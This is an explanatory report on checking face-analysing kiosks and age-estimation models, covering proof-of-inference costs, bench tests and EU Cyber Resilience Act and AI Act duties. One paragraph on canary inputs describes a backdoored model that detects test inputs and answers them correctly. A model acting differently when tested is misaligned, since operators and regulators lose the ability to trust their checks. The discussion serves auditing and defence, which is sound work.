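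Checking a proof usually takes little computation, but producing one takes a great deal. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) sped up production by dividing a model into parts and proving them in parallel on a server with 192 processor cores and 756 gigabytes of memory. The image-recognition networks AlexNet and VGG16 took 9.8 and 20.6 seconds per proof, using 11 and 17 gigabytes. *ZKTorch* (2025) covers a wider range of models and was tested on a server with 64 threads and 4 terabytes of memory.

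| Model | Weights | Input | Time to produce the proof | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, a language model | 117 million | 64 tokens | 31 seconds | Sanjaya and colleagues |
| RNNT, a speech model | 120 million | One step | 19 seconds | *ZKTorch* |
| BERT, a text model | 110 million | One token | 15 minutes | *ZKTorch* |
| LLaMA-2-7B, a language model | 7 billion | One token | 44 minutes | *ZKTorch* |
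| ResNet-50, an image model | 25.6 million | One picture | 1 hour 45 minutes | *ZKTorch* |
| 3D-UNet, a model for 3D images | 19 million | One 3D image | 6.6 days | *ZKTorch* |

Running GPT-2 without a proof took about 0.09 seconds on the same server, so the proof took over 300 times as long. The number of weights is a poor guide to how much computation a proof needs. An image model reuses each weight at many positions in the image, and the proof has to cover every use. Kiosk models are often small but process images, so their proofs can need more computation than their size suggests.

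Proving time also depends on the proof system and the hardware. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an older system designed for graphics chips took 388 seconds for LLaMA-2-7B, much less than ZKTorch on ordinary processors. The paper's own method took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the calculation and a tiny fraction of that to open one sample for inspection. It is this fast because it checks only selected paths through the network, and it reveals the weights along them. Complete proofs are still impractical for long answers. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that 2,000 tokens from a 13-billion-weight model would take about 23 days to commit to and 18 days to prove.

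A complete proof of every answer currently takes more computing resources than any kiosk or phone has. Proving an answer from GPT-2 needed 211 gigabytes of memory. Proving the parts of a model one after another cut peak memory by a factor of up to 8.1, but loses the benefit of proving them in parallel. *ZK-APEX* (2025) produced proofs on an iPhone 14 Pro Max, taking a few hours for one block of an image model. Those proofs showed that the phone had correctly removed the influence of certain data from the model, which is a different task from proving an answer.

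A checkout could produce proofs only for disputed decisions and do so overnight, or it could send the work to a large server. Either way, it would have to keep the customer's picture until the proof was finished, and using a server would mean sending the picture off the device. The proof would also cover a version of the model converted to whole-number arithmetic, not the original. ZKTorch's version of ResNet-50 was 76.0% accurate, compared with 76.5% for the reference model, so a borderline customer might get a different answer from the proven version.

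An inspector who has the weights and the input can more simply rerun the model instead of relying on a proof. In *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026), proving one block of a language model took 41 seconds and checking the proof took 0.21 seconds, while running the block again took 0.09 seconds. Proofs are worth the extra computation mainly when the maker won't reveal the weights even to an inspector, or when the input has to stay private.

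### Buying the device and testing it

A consumer group or regulator can also buy a kiosk, try it on people of known ages, and record what it does. This tests the camera, image processing, weights and threshold together, without the maker's help.

Suppose a maker claims that its checkout wrongly approves 2% of 17-year-olds. If that were true, a test with 500 of them should produce about 10 wrong approvals. If it produces 25, the claim is almost certainly wrong for those test conditions, because a result that high would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tests. The testers need 500 different people, since the model will probably repeat a mistake on the same face. They also need to set up the lighting and camera height as a shop would.

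An operator can run a smaller version of this test on machines already in use by sending them inputs with known answers, which Oesch and colleagues call canaries. They consider canaries the main defence against a backdoor in an official release, because the backdoored model will have the correct hash and signature. But no finite set of inputs can rule out a trigger that nobody has tried. A compromised device might also detect the canaries and answer them correctly, so the operator should change them often and make them look like ordinary customer inputs.

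A bench test applies to one machine on one day. The kiosk in the shop may have a different threshold or a newer model installed after the test. If the laboratory publishes the hashes of the package it tested and the shop's verifier uses them as reference values, attestation can show which other machines have loaded the model whose performance the bench test measured.

### Applied to a face-analysing kiosk

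The University of Waterloo's snack machines and Cadillac Fairview's mall directories would probably have passed attestation, because they were running software their suppliers had installed. A site owner who received only a "pass" would have learned nothing about the cameras. A readable list of components might have included the face-analysis program, but somebody would have had to read it and recognise the name.

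| Check | What it could have shown | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation, pass or fail only | The supplier's approved software was loaded | That the approved software analysed faces |
| Attestation with a component list | The name of the face-analysis program | What the program sent and what the supplier kept |
| Cryptographic proof | An age estimate came from the committed model | Any other use of the picture |
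| Bench test with a network recording | Whether the machine reacted to faces and sent data | What happened to the data on the supplier's servers |
| Copy of the device's storage | Programs and records left on the machine | Records that existed only on the supplier's servers |

Before signing its contract, the university could have asked for one machine to test. Opening it would have revealed the optical sensor. Testers could then have recorded the network traffic while people walked past, stood in front of the machine or bought something, and repeated the test with the sensor covered.

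Even if encryption had hidden the contents of the messages, testers could still have learned something from their size and timing. Cadillac Fairview's mall directory sent 128 numbers for every face. If each number takes up 4 bytes, that is 512 bytes per face, while an age and a gender fit in two. If the messages had grown by about 512 bytes with each extra face, the testers would have had good reason to ask the company what else the directory was sending.

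## What do product-safety, cybersecurity and AI laws require?

Testers who found a vending machine sending out data about faces could not force anyone to stop it. Canadian regulators relied on privacy law, which covers personal data but not whether a model is secure or up to date. Two newer European Union laws go further. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) sets security rules for hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. The AI Act sets rules that depend mainly on what an AI system is for.

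The CRA puts most duties on the "manufacturer", which it defines as the company that markets a product under its own name. If a checkout carries company A's brand, A is responsible for the age estimator inside it, even if company D developed the model. The AI Act divides duties mainly between a "provider", which markets the AI system, and a "deployer", which uses it and is usually the operator. A site owner that is none of these has no duties under either law.

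The CRA does not apply to medical devices and cars, which have their own rules. It also leaves out products with no foreseeable data connection. A checkout that can work offline is still covered if it normally connects to the shop's network.

### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, lists the new dates. The Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*.

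| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Act's general rules, including notices to people whom a system categorises by their faces |
| 11 September 2026 | Fault reporting under the CRA |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new prohibitions in the AI Act, and the duty to mark AI-generated content for systems marketed before August |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for the high-risk uses listed in its Annex III |
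| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the CRA's duties for makers |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices |

The Annex III duties had been due in August 2026, according to the National Law Review, so the amendment delayed them by 16 months.

The AI Act's duties on logs, modifications and registration apply only to high-risk systems, and it is unclear whether an age check is one. The high-risk list in Annex III includes systems that categorise people by "sensitive or protected attributes" inferred from biometric data. EU law prohibits some kinds of age discrimination, so age could count as a protected attribute. However, the Act's explanatory recitals link this category to the sensitive data listed in EU data protection law, such as ethnic origin and health, and that list does not include age. An ordinary age check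 is therefore probably not high-risk, though its maker cannot be sure, because recitals help to interpret a law but cannot override its articles.

### Knowing the components

From December 2027, the maker must draw up a machine-readable software bill of materials for each product. The bill needs to cover only "the top-level dependencies", so the one for A's checkout could list D's face-analysis library but omit the base model inside it.

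The maker must give this list to a market surveillance authority, the national body that inspects products, if the authority needs it to check compliance. The maker can choose whether to share it with buyers, including the retailer. A retailer that wants to use its registry to trace a faulty base model therefore has to ask for the list in its contract.

The list might not have to include the model, because the CRA defines software as the part of a system "which consists of computer code". A March 2026 draft of *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) says that computer code can mean machine code, which a processor executes directly, or source code written in a programming language. A weights file contains numbers, not instructions. Read literally, the definition would let a maker leave the age-estimation model off the list and include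 only the program that runs it.

One odd result of that reading is that the same estimator could be data on one checkout and software on another, because compiling a model for a particular chip turns it into instructions. The draft also treats any software a device needs for its intended functions as part of the product, even if it arrives separately, and an age check cannot work without its weights. The law firm CMS discusses AI models as a source of cybersecurity risks and reporting duties under the CRA, whether a company uses a commercial service or an open-source model.

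The CRA requires makers to protect stored data and configuration, as well as programs, against unauthorised changes. This covers both the weights and the age threshold, so the definition matters little for tampering and mainly affects the bill of materials. The Commission adopted its final guidance in July 2026, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

### Sending updates

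From December 2027, makers must fix vulnerabilities without delay and normally provide the security updates for free. Where automatic updates are suitable, they must be on by default, but users must be able to turn them off or postpone them. Makers must also send security fixes separately from new functions "where technically feasible". Apple sends its language model and its security fixes in one system update, and might argue that the two are too closely connected to separate.

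This support must last at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the final guidance, emphasises that the period must reflect how long people will use the product. A shop that can reasonably expect to use a checkout for ten years can therefore argue for ten years of fixes. Before the shop buys the checkout, the maker must state the month and year when support ends.

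Under the CRA, makers of software can stop fixing security flaws in an old version after a substantial upgrade, but only if users can move to the new version without paying for it or for changes to their equipment. If a new language model needs more memory than older computers have, the maker would have to keep fixing the old model. The duty covers only security, so the CRA does not oblige anyone to retrain an age estimator that becomes less accurate because customers have changed.

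### When an update makes a new product

Under the CRA, a "substantial modification" is a change that affects a product's compliance with the security requirements or alters the purpose for which the maker assessed it. After such a change, the maker has to assess the product again. Retraining an age estimator to work better on people wearing hats would not normally qualify, because the purpose and the security risks stay the same.

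Adding face analysis to an ordinary camera would probably count as a substantial modification. In the closest example in the European Commission's draft, an app that organises emails and documents gets an update that profiles its users and makes automated decisions about what they see. The draft classes the update as a substantial modification because the maker had not considered it in the original risk assessment.

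The draft treats planned functions differently. In another example, a factory monitoring system is sold with its automatic controls switched off. Its maker assessed the risks of those controls in advance, so switching them on later is not a substantial modification. By the same reasoning, a company could sell a vending machine with face analysis switched off and activate that function two years later without a new assessment. The original documents would have to cover the function, but a buyer who read only the sales brochure might miss it.

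The AI Act has its own definition of a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. A change counts if it alters the system's purpose, or if it affects compliance with the Act's requirements and the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment. Because those requirements include accuracy, a retrained model that makes more mistakes about older women could need a new assessment under the AI Act but not under the CRA. Planned retraining can go ahead without a new assessment, much as it can under an FDA change plan.

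The laws also differ on changes an operator makes. Under the CRA, a retailer that substantially modifies its own checkout takes on a manufacturer's duties only if it then supplies the checkout to someone else. Under the AI Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider even if it keeps the system for its own use.

### Keeping logs

The CRA requires products to record relevant internal activity, such as access to data or changes to functions, but lets the user opt out. The recording requirement should cover a technician changing the age threshold, but it does not clearly cover each age estimate.

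The AI Act's logging duty is stronger but covers only high-risk systems, which must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the provider and deployer must each keep the logs for at least six months "to the extent such logs are under their control". If a checkout's age check turned out to be high-risk, erasing its log after 30 days would break this rule.

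An offline device can easily store a record of its decisions. A checkout that makes 500 decisions a day would record 91,500 in 183 days, which would take up about 9 megabytes at 100 bytes each.

Control is harder to establish. While the checkout is offline, its maker cannot retrieve the log. The retailer has the machine but may not have the password or the software to read the file. Each company could argue that the other controls the log, or that neither does. A contract can solve this by giving the retailer a way to export the log and responsibility for keeping it. The retailer would also have to export the log before a technician replaced the storage.

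### Reporting faults

CRA reporting is the duty that already applies. The regulation puts it mainly on manufacturers, although NCSC Ireland's government web page *EU Cyber Resilience Act* states that "all entities" must report. Manufacturers send reports through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which passes them to national response teams. The duty covers products sold before December 2027 as well as new ones, so it applies to many checkouts already in shops.

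A maker must report any vulnerability that someone is actively exploiting and any severe security incident. After becoming aware of either, it has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix for a vulnerability, or within a month of the fuller notification for an incident. The maker must also inform affected users, which for a checkout presumably means the retailer, not every shopper.

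A vulnerability is a weakness or flaw "that can be exploited by a cyber threat". This definition fits some AI model failures much better than others.

| Failure | Is it a vulnerability under the CRA? |
|---|---|
| A stranger can change the age threshold with a factory password | Yes, because the flaw gives the stranger unauthorised control |
| Invisible characters get a phishing message past a filter | Probably, because an attacker deliberately exploits the flaw |
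| A photograph of an older person fools the age check | Arguably, because the shopper deliberately defeats a control |
| A 17-year-old who looks older passes the age check | Probably not, because nobody has exploited anything |
| The model wrongly sends more Black than white adults to an employee | Probably not, because the harm needs no attacker |

A high-risk AI product that meets the CRA's security requirements can satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, but the CRA expressly leaves the AI Act's rules on accuracy and robustness in place. This suggests that lawmakers considered ordinary errors a matter for the AI Act rather than the CRA.

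The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, including breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination could qualify. But if an age check is not high-risk, its maker may have no duty under either law to report biased results. Customers could still complain under equality or data protection law if they knew the model treated them differently.

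Compensation is just as uneven under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and covers products sold after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective medical model may have a claim, but an adult wrongly refused a beer does not, because they have suffered no injury, property damage or loss of data.

A maker that receives little information from its devices may never learn of even a clear vulnerability. One that collects no telemetry and discourages complaints will therefore have fewer problems to report than a careful competitor. cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) explains that the reporting period starts when an initial assessment gives the maker reasonable certainty. When the reporting platform opened in September, it did not record that moment for exploited vulnerabilities, so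 makers have to prove it from their own records.

### Registering the system and telling people

The CRA does not create a public register of products. Under the AI Act, providers must register most Annex III systems in an EU database before selling them. Public authorities that deploy such systems must also register their use, but a private supermarket generally does not have to. High-risk AI in a medical instrument falls under the separate product-safety category and does not have to appear in this database. As with other public registers, an entry would not show which shops have the age estimator.

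Since 2 August 2026, the Act has required deployers to inform people when a system categorises them using biometric data, whether or not the system is high-risk. The recitals give sex and age as examples of such categories. An EU university with snack machines like Waterloo's could therefore expect the deployer to put up a notice.

The law exempts categorisation that is secondary to another service and strictly necessary for technical reasons. A retailer could argue that this exemption covers an age check, but the argument is weak because an employee can check the customer's identity card instead.

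It can be hard to tell who the deployer is. At Waterloo, Adaria ran the machines but apparently did not know about the face analysis, while Invenda's cloud service received the results. If companies in a similar EU supply chain disagreed about who was using the system, each could leave it to another to give the notice. The university might not qualify as a deployer if it had only rented out the floor space.

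The CRA requires the maker to tell the user the product's purpose, its essential functions, the support period and how to remove data safely. The maker decides how to describe the purpose, and that description also determines what data the product may process. If Invenda described its machine as selling snacks and measuring its audience, the age estimates would be easier to justify under the CRA, though data protection law would still apply.

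### Britain, the United States and China

Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has applied to connected consumer products since April 2024. It covers a phone with a language model but not a kiosk sold only to businesses. The Act bans universal default passwords and requires makers to publish a contact for security reports and the minimum period they will provide security updates. It does not set a minimum length for that period or require a bill of materials.

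The United States uses the government's buying power through the Internet of Things Cybersecurity Improvement Act of 2020. A federal agency generally may not buy or use a connected device that would prevent the agency from following NIST's security standards. The duty falls on the agency, but makers that want its business have to adapt. The law does not bind private buyers such as supermarkets, and its definition of covered devices excludes conventional computers and smartphones.

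China's facial recognition measures, in force since June 2025, require face data to stay inside the recognition device unless another law allows otherwise or the person gives separate consent to its transmission over the internet. This reduces the risk of a central database like the one investigators found at Mappedin, but it also leaves more of the evidence on the device. The measures concern technology that identifies individuals, so they may not cover a model that only estimates age.

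### One checkout from sale to retirement

Suppose A sells a self-checkout to retailer B in January 2028. C owns the building, D supplied the age estimator, and the age check is not high-risk.

| Event | What EU law requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| January 2028: sale | A assesses the security risks, draws up the bill of materials, declares that the product complies, and promises fixes until January 2036 | B has no right to the bill of materials |
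| February 2028: installation | B tells shoppers about the age estimates | C has no duty to ask what the camera does |
| May 2028: B lowers the threshold from 25 to 21 | The checkout records the change, unless B has opted out of logging | Nobody has to retest the age check |
| June 2029: A installs a retrained model | A updates its security documents if necessary | Nobody has to tell B how the error rate has changed |
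| March 2030: teenagers fool the camera with photographs | A reports it if the trick counts as an exploited vulnerability | B has no duty under the CRA to tell A |
| June 2034: A goes out of business | A warns the authorities and, as far as possible, its users | Nobody has to take over the updates |
| October 2036: B scraps the checkout | A's product must already include a secure way to erase its data | The CRA does not make B use it |

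A manufacturer would normally certify its own product. The Cyber Resilience Act has stricter procedures for some products, including biometric readers that control access, but a self-checkout's main function is selling groceries. Containing a component from the stricter category would not by itself put the whole checkout there. The checkout might therefore go on sale without an independent laboratory having examined its age check.

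Suppose A confirms the photograph problem at 10:00 on Monday 4 March 2030. If it counts as an exploited vulnerability, A's early warning is due by 10:00 on Tuesday and the fuller notification by 10:00 on Thursday. If A releases a fix on 20 March, its final report is due by 3 April. None of these deadlines starts if B's employees notice the trick and watch the teenagers more closely without telling A. B can prevent this by agreeing in the contract to report such tricks to A.

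A's closure in 2034 leaves a larger gap, because its promise of support until 2036 is now of little use to B. The law does not require A to have deposited its source code or signing keys with anyone, so B has only the arrangements it made before the sale. When B scraps the checkout, data protection law still requires whichever company is responsible for any personal data on it to handle that data securely.

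If an age check turned out to be high-risk, several entries in the table would change. The provider would have to register it, keep records and test its accuracy, and B would have to keep any logs under its control. If the age check carried D's brand, D could be the provider under the AI Act while A remained the manufacturer under the CRA. Shoppers would be better protected, but the two companies would have to agree on who assesses a retrained model.

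### The industry's case against heavier duties

Makers can reasonably object to having to prove compliance before the EU has settled how to measure it. As of 27 July 2026, the EU had not officially listed any technical standard that would give makers who follow it a presumption of compliance with the CRA. Without one, each company has to work out for itself what is enough, and it may have to redo the work later. Companies may also have to report one incident under several laws. Orrick notes that CRA reporting overlaps with data protection law and the EU's network security rules.

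Small companies find these requirements hardest to meet. cyberresilienceact.eu, which also offers compliance tools, reports that ENISA found smaller firms were more aware of the CRA than able to comply with it in practice. The guide lists risk assessments and bills of materials as particular difficulties. A five-person company that makes age estimators might spend months on documents that a large competitor could give to its legal department. If the smaller company left the market, shops would have fewer models to choose from.

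Lawmakers have accepted some of this. Micro and small enterprises face no fine for missing the CRA's 24-hour deadline, and the AI Act's delay gives everyone more time. Heavier logging could also weaken the privacy benefit of local processing, especially if makers respond by sending every record to the cloud.

These arguments are good reasons to publish standards first, combine the reporting forms and keep detailed logs on the device. They are less convincing as objections to the cheaper duties missing from the law. A maker that has already drawn up a bill of materials for the authorities could send the retailer a copy at almost no cost. It could also include a hash of the model's weights and tell the retailer when a retrained model has a different error rate. Trade secrets might justify leaving out some suppliers' names or details of the training data, but not hiding that a snack machine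 analyses faces.
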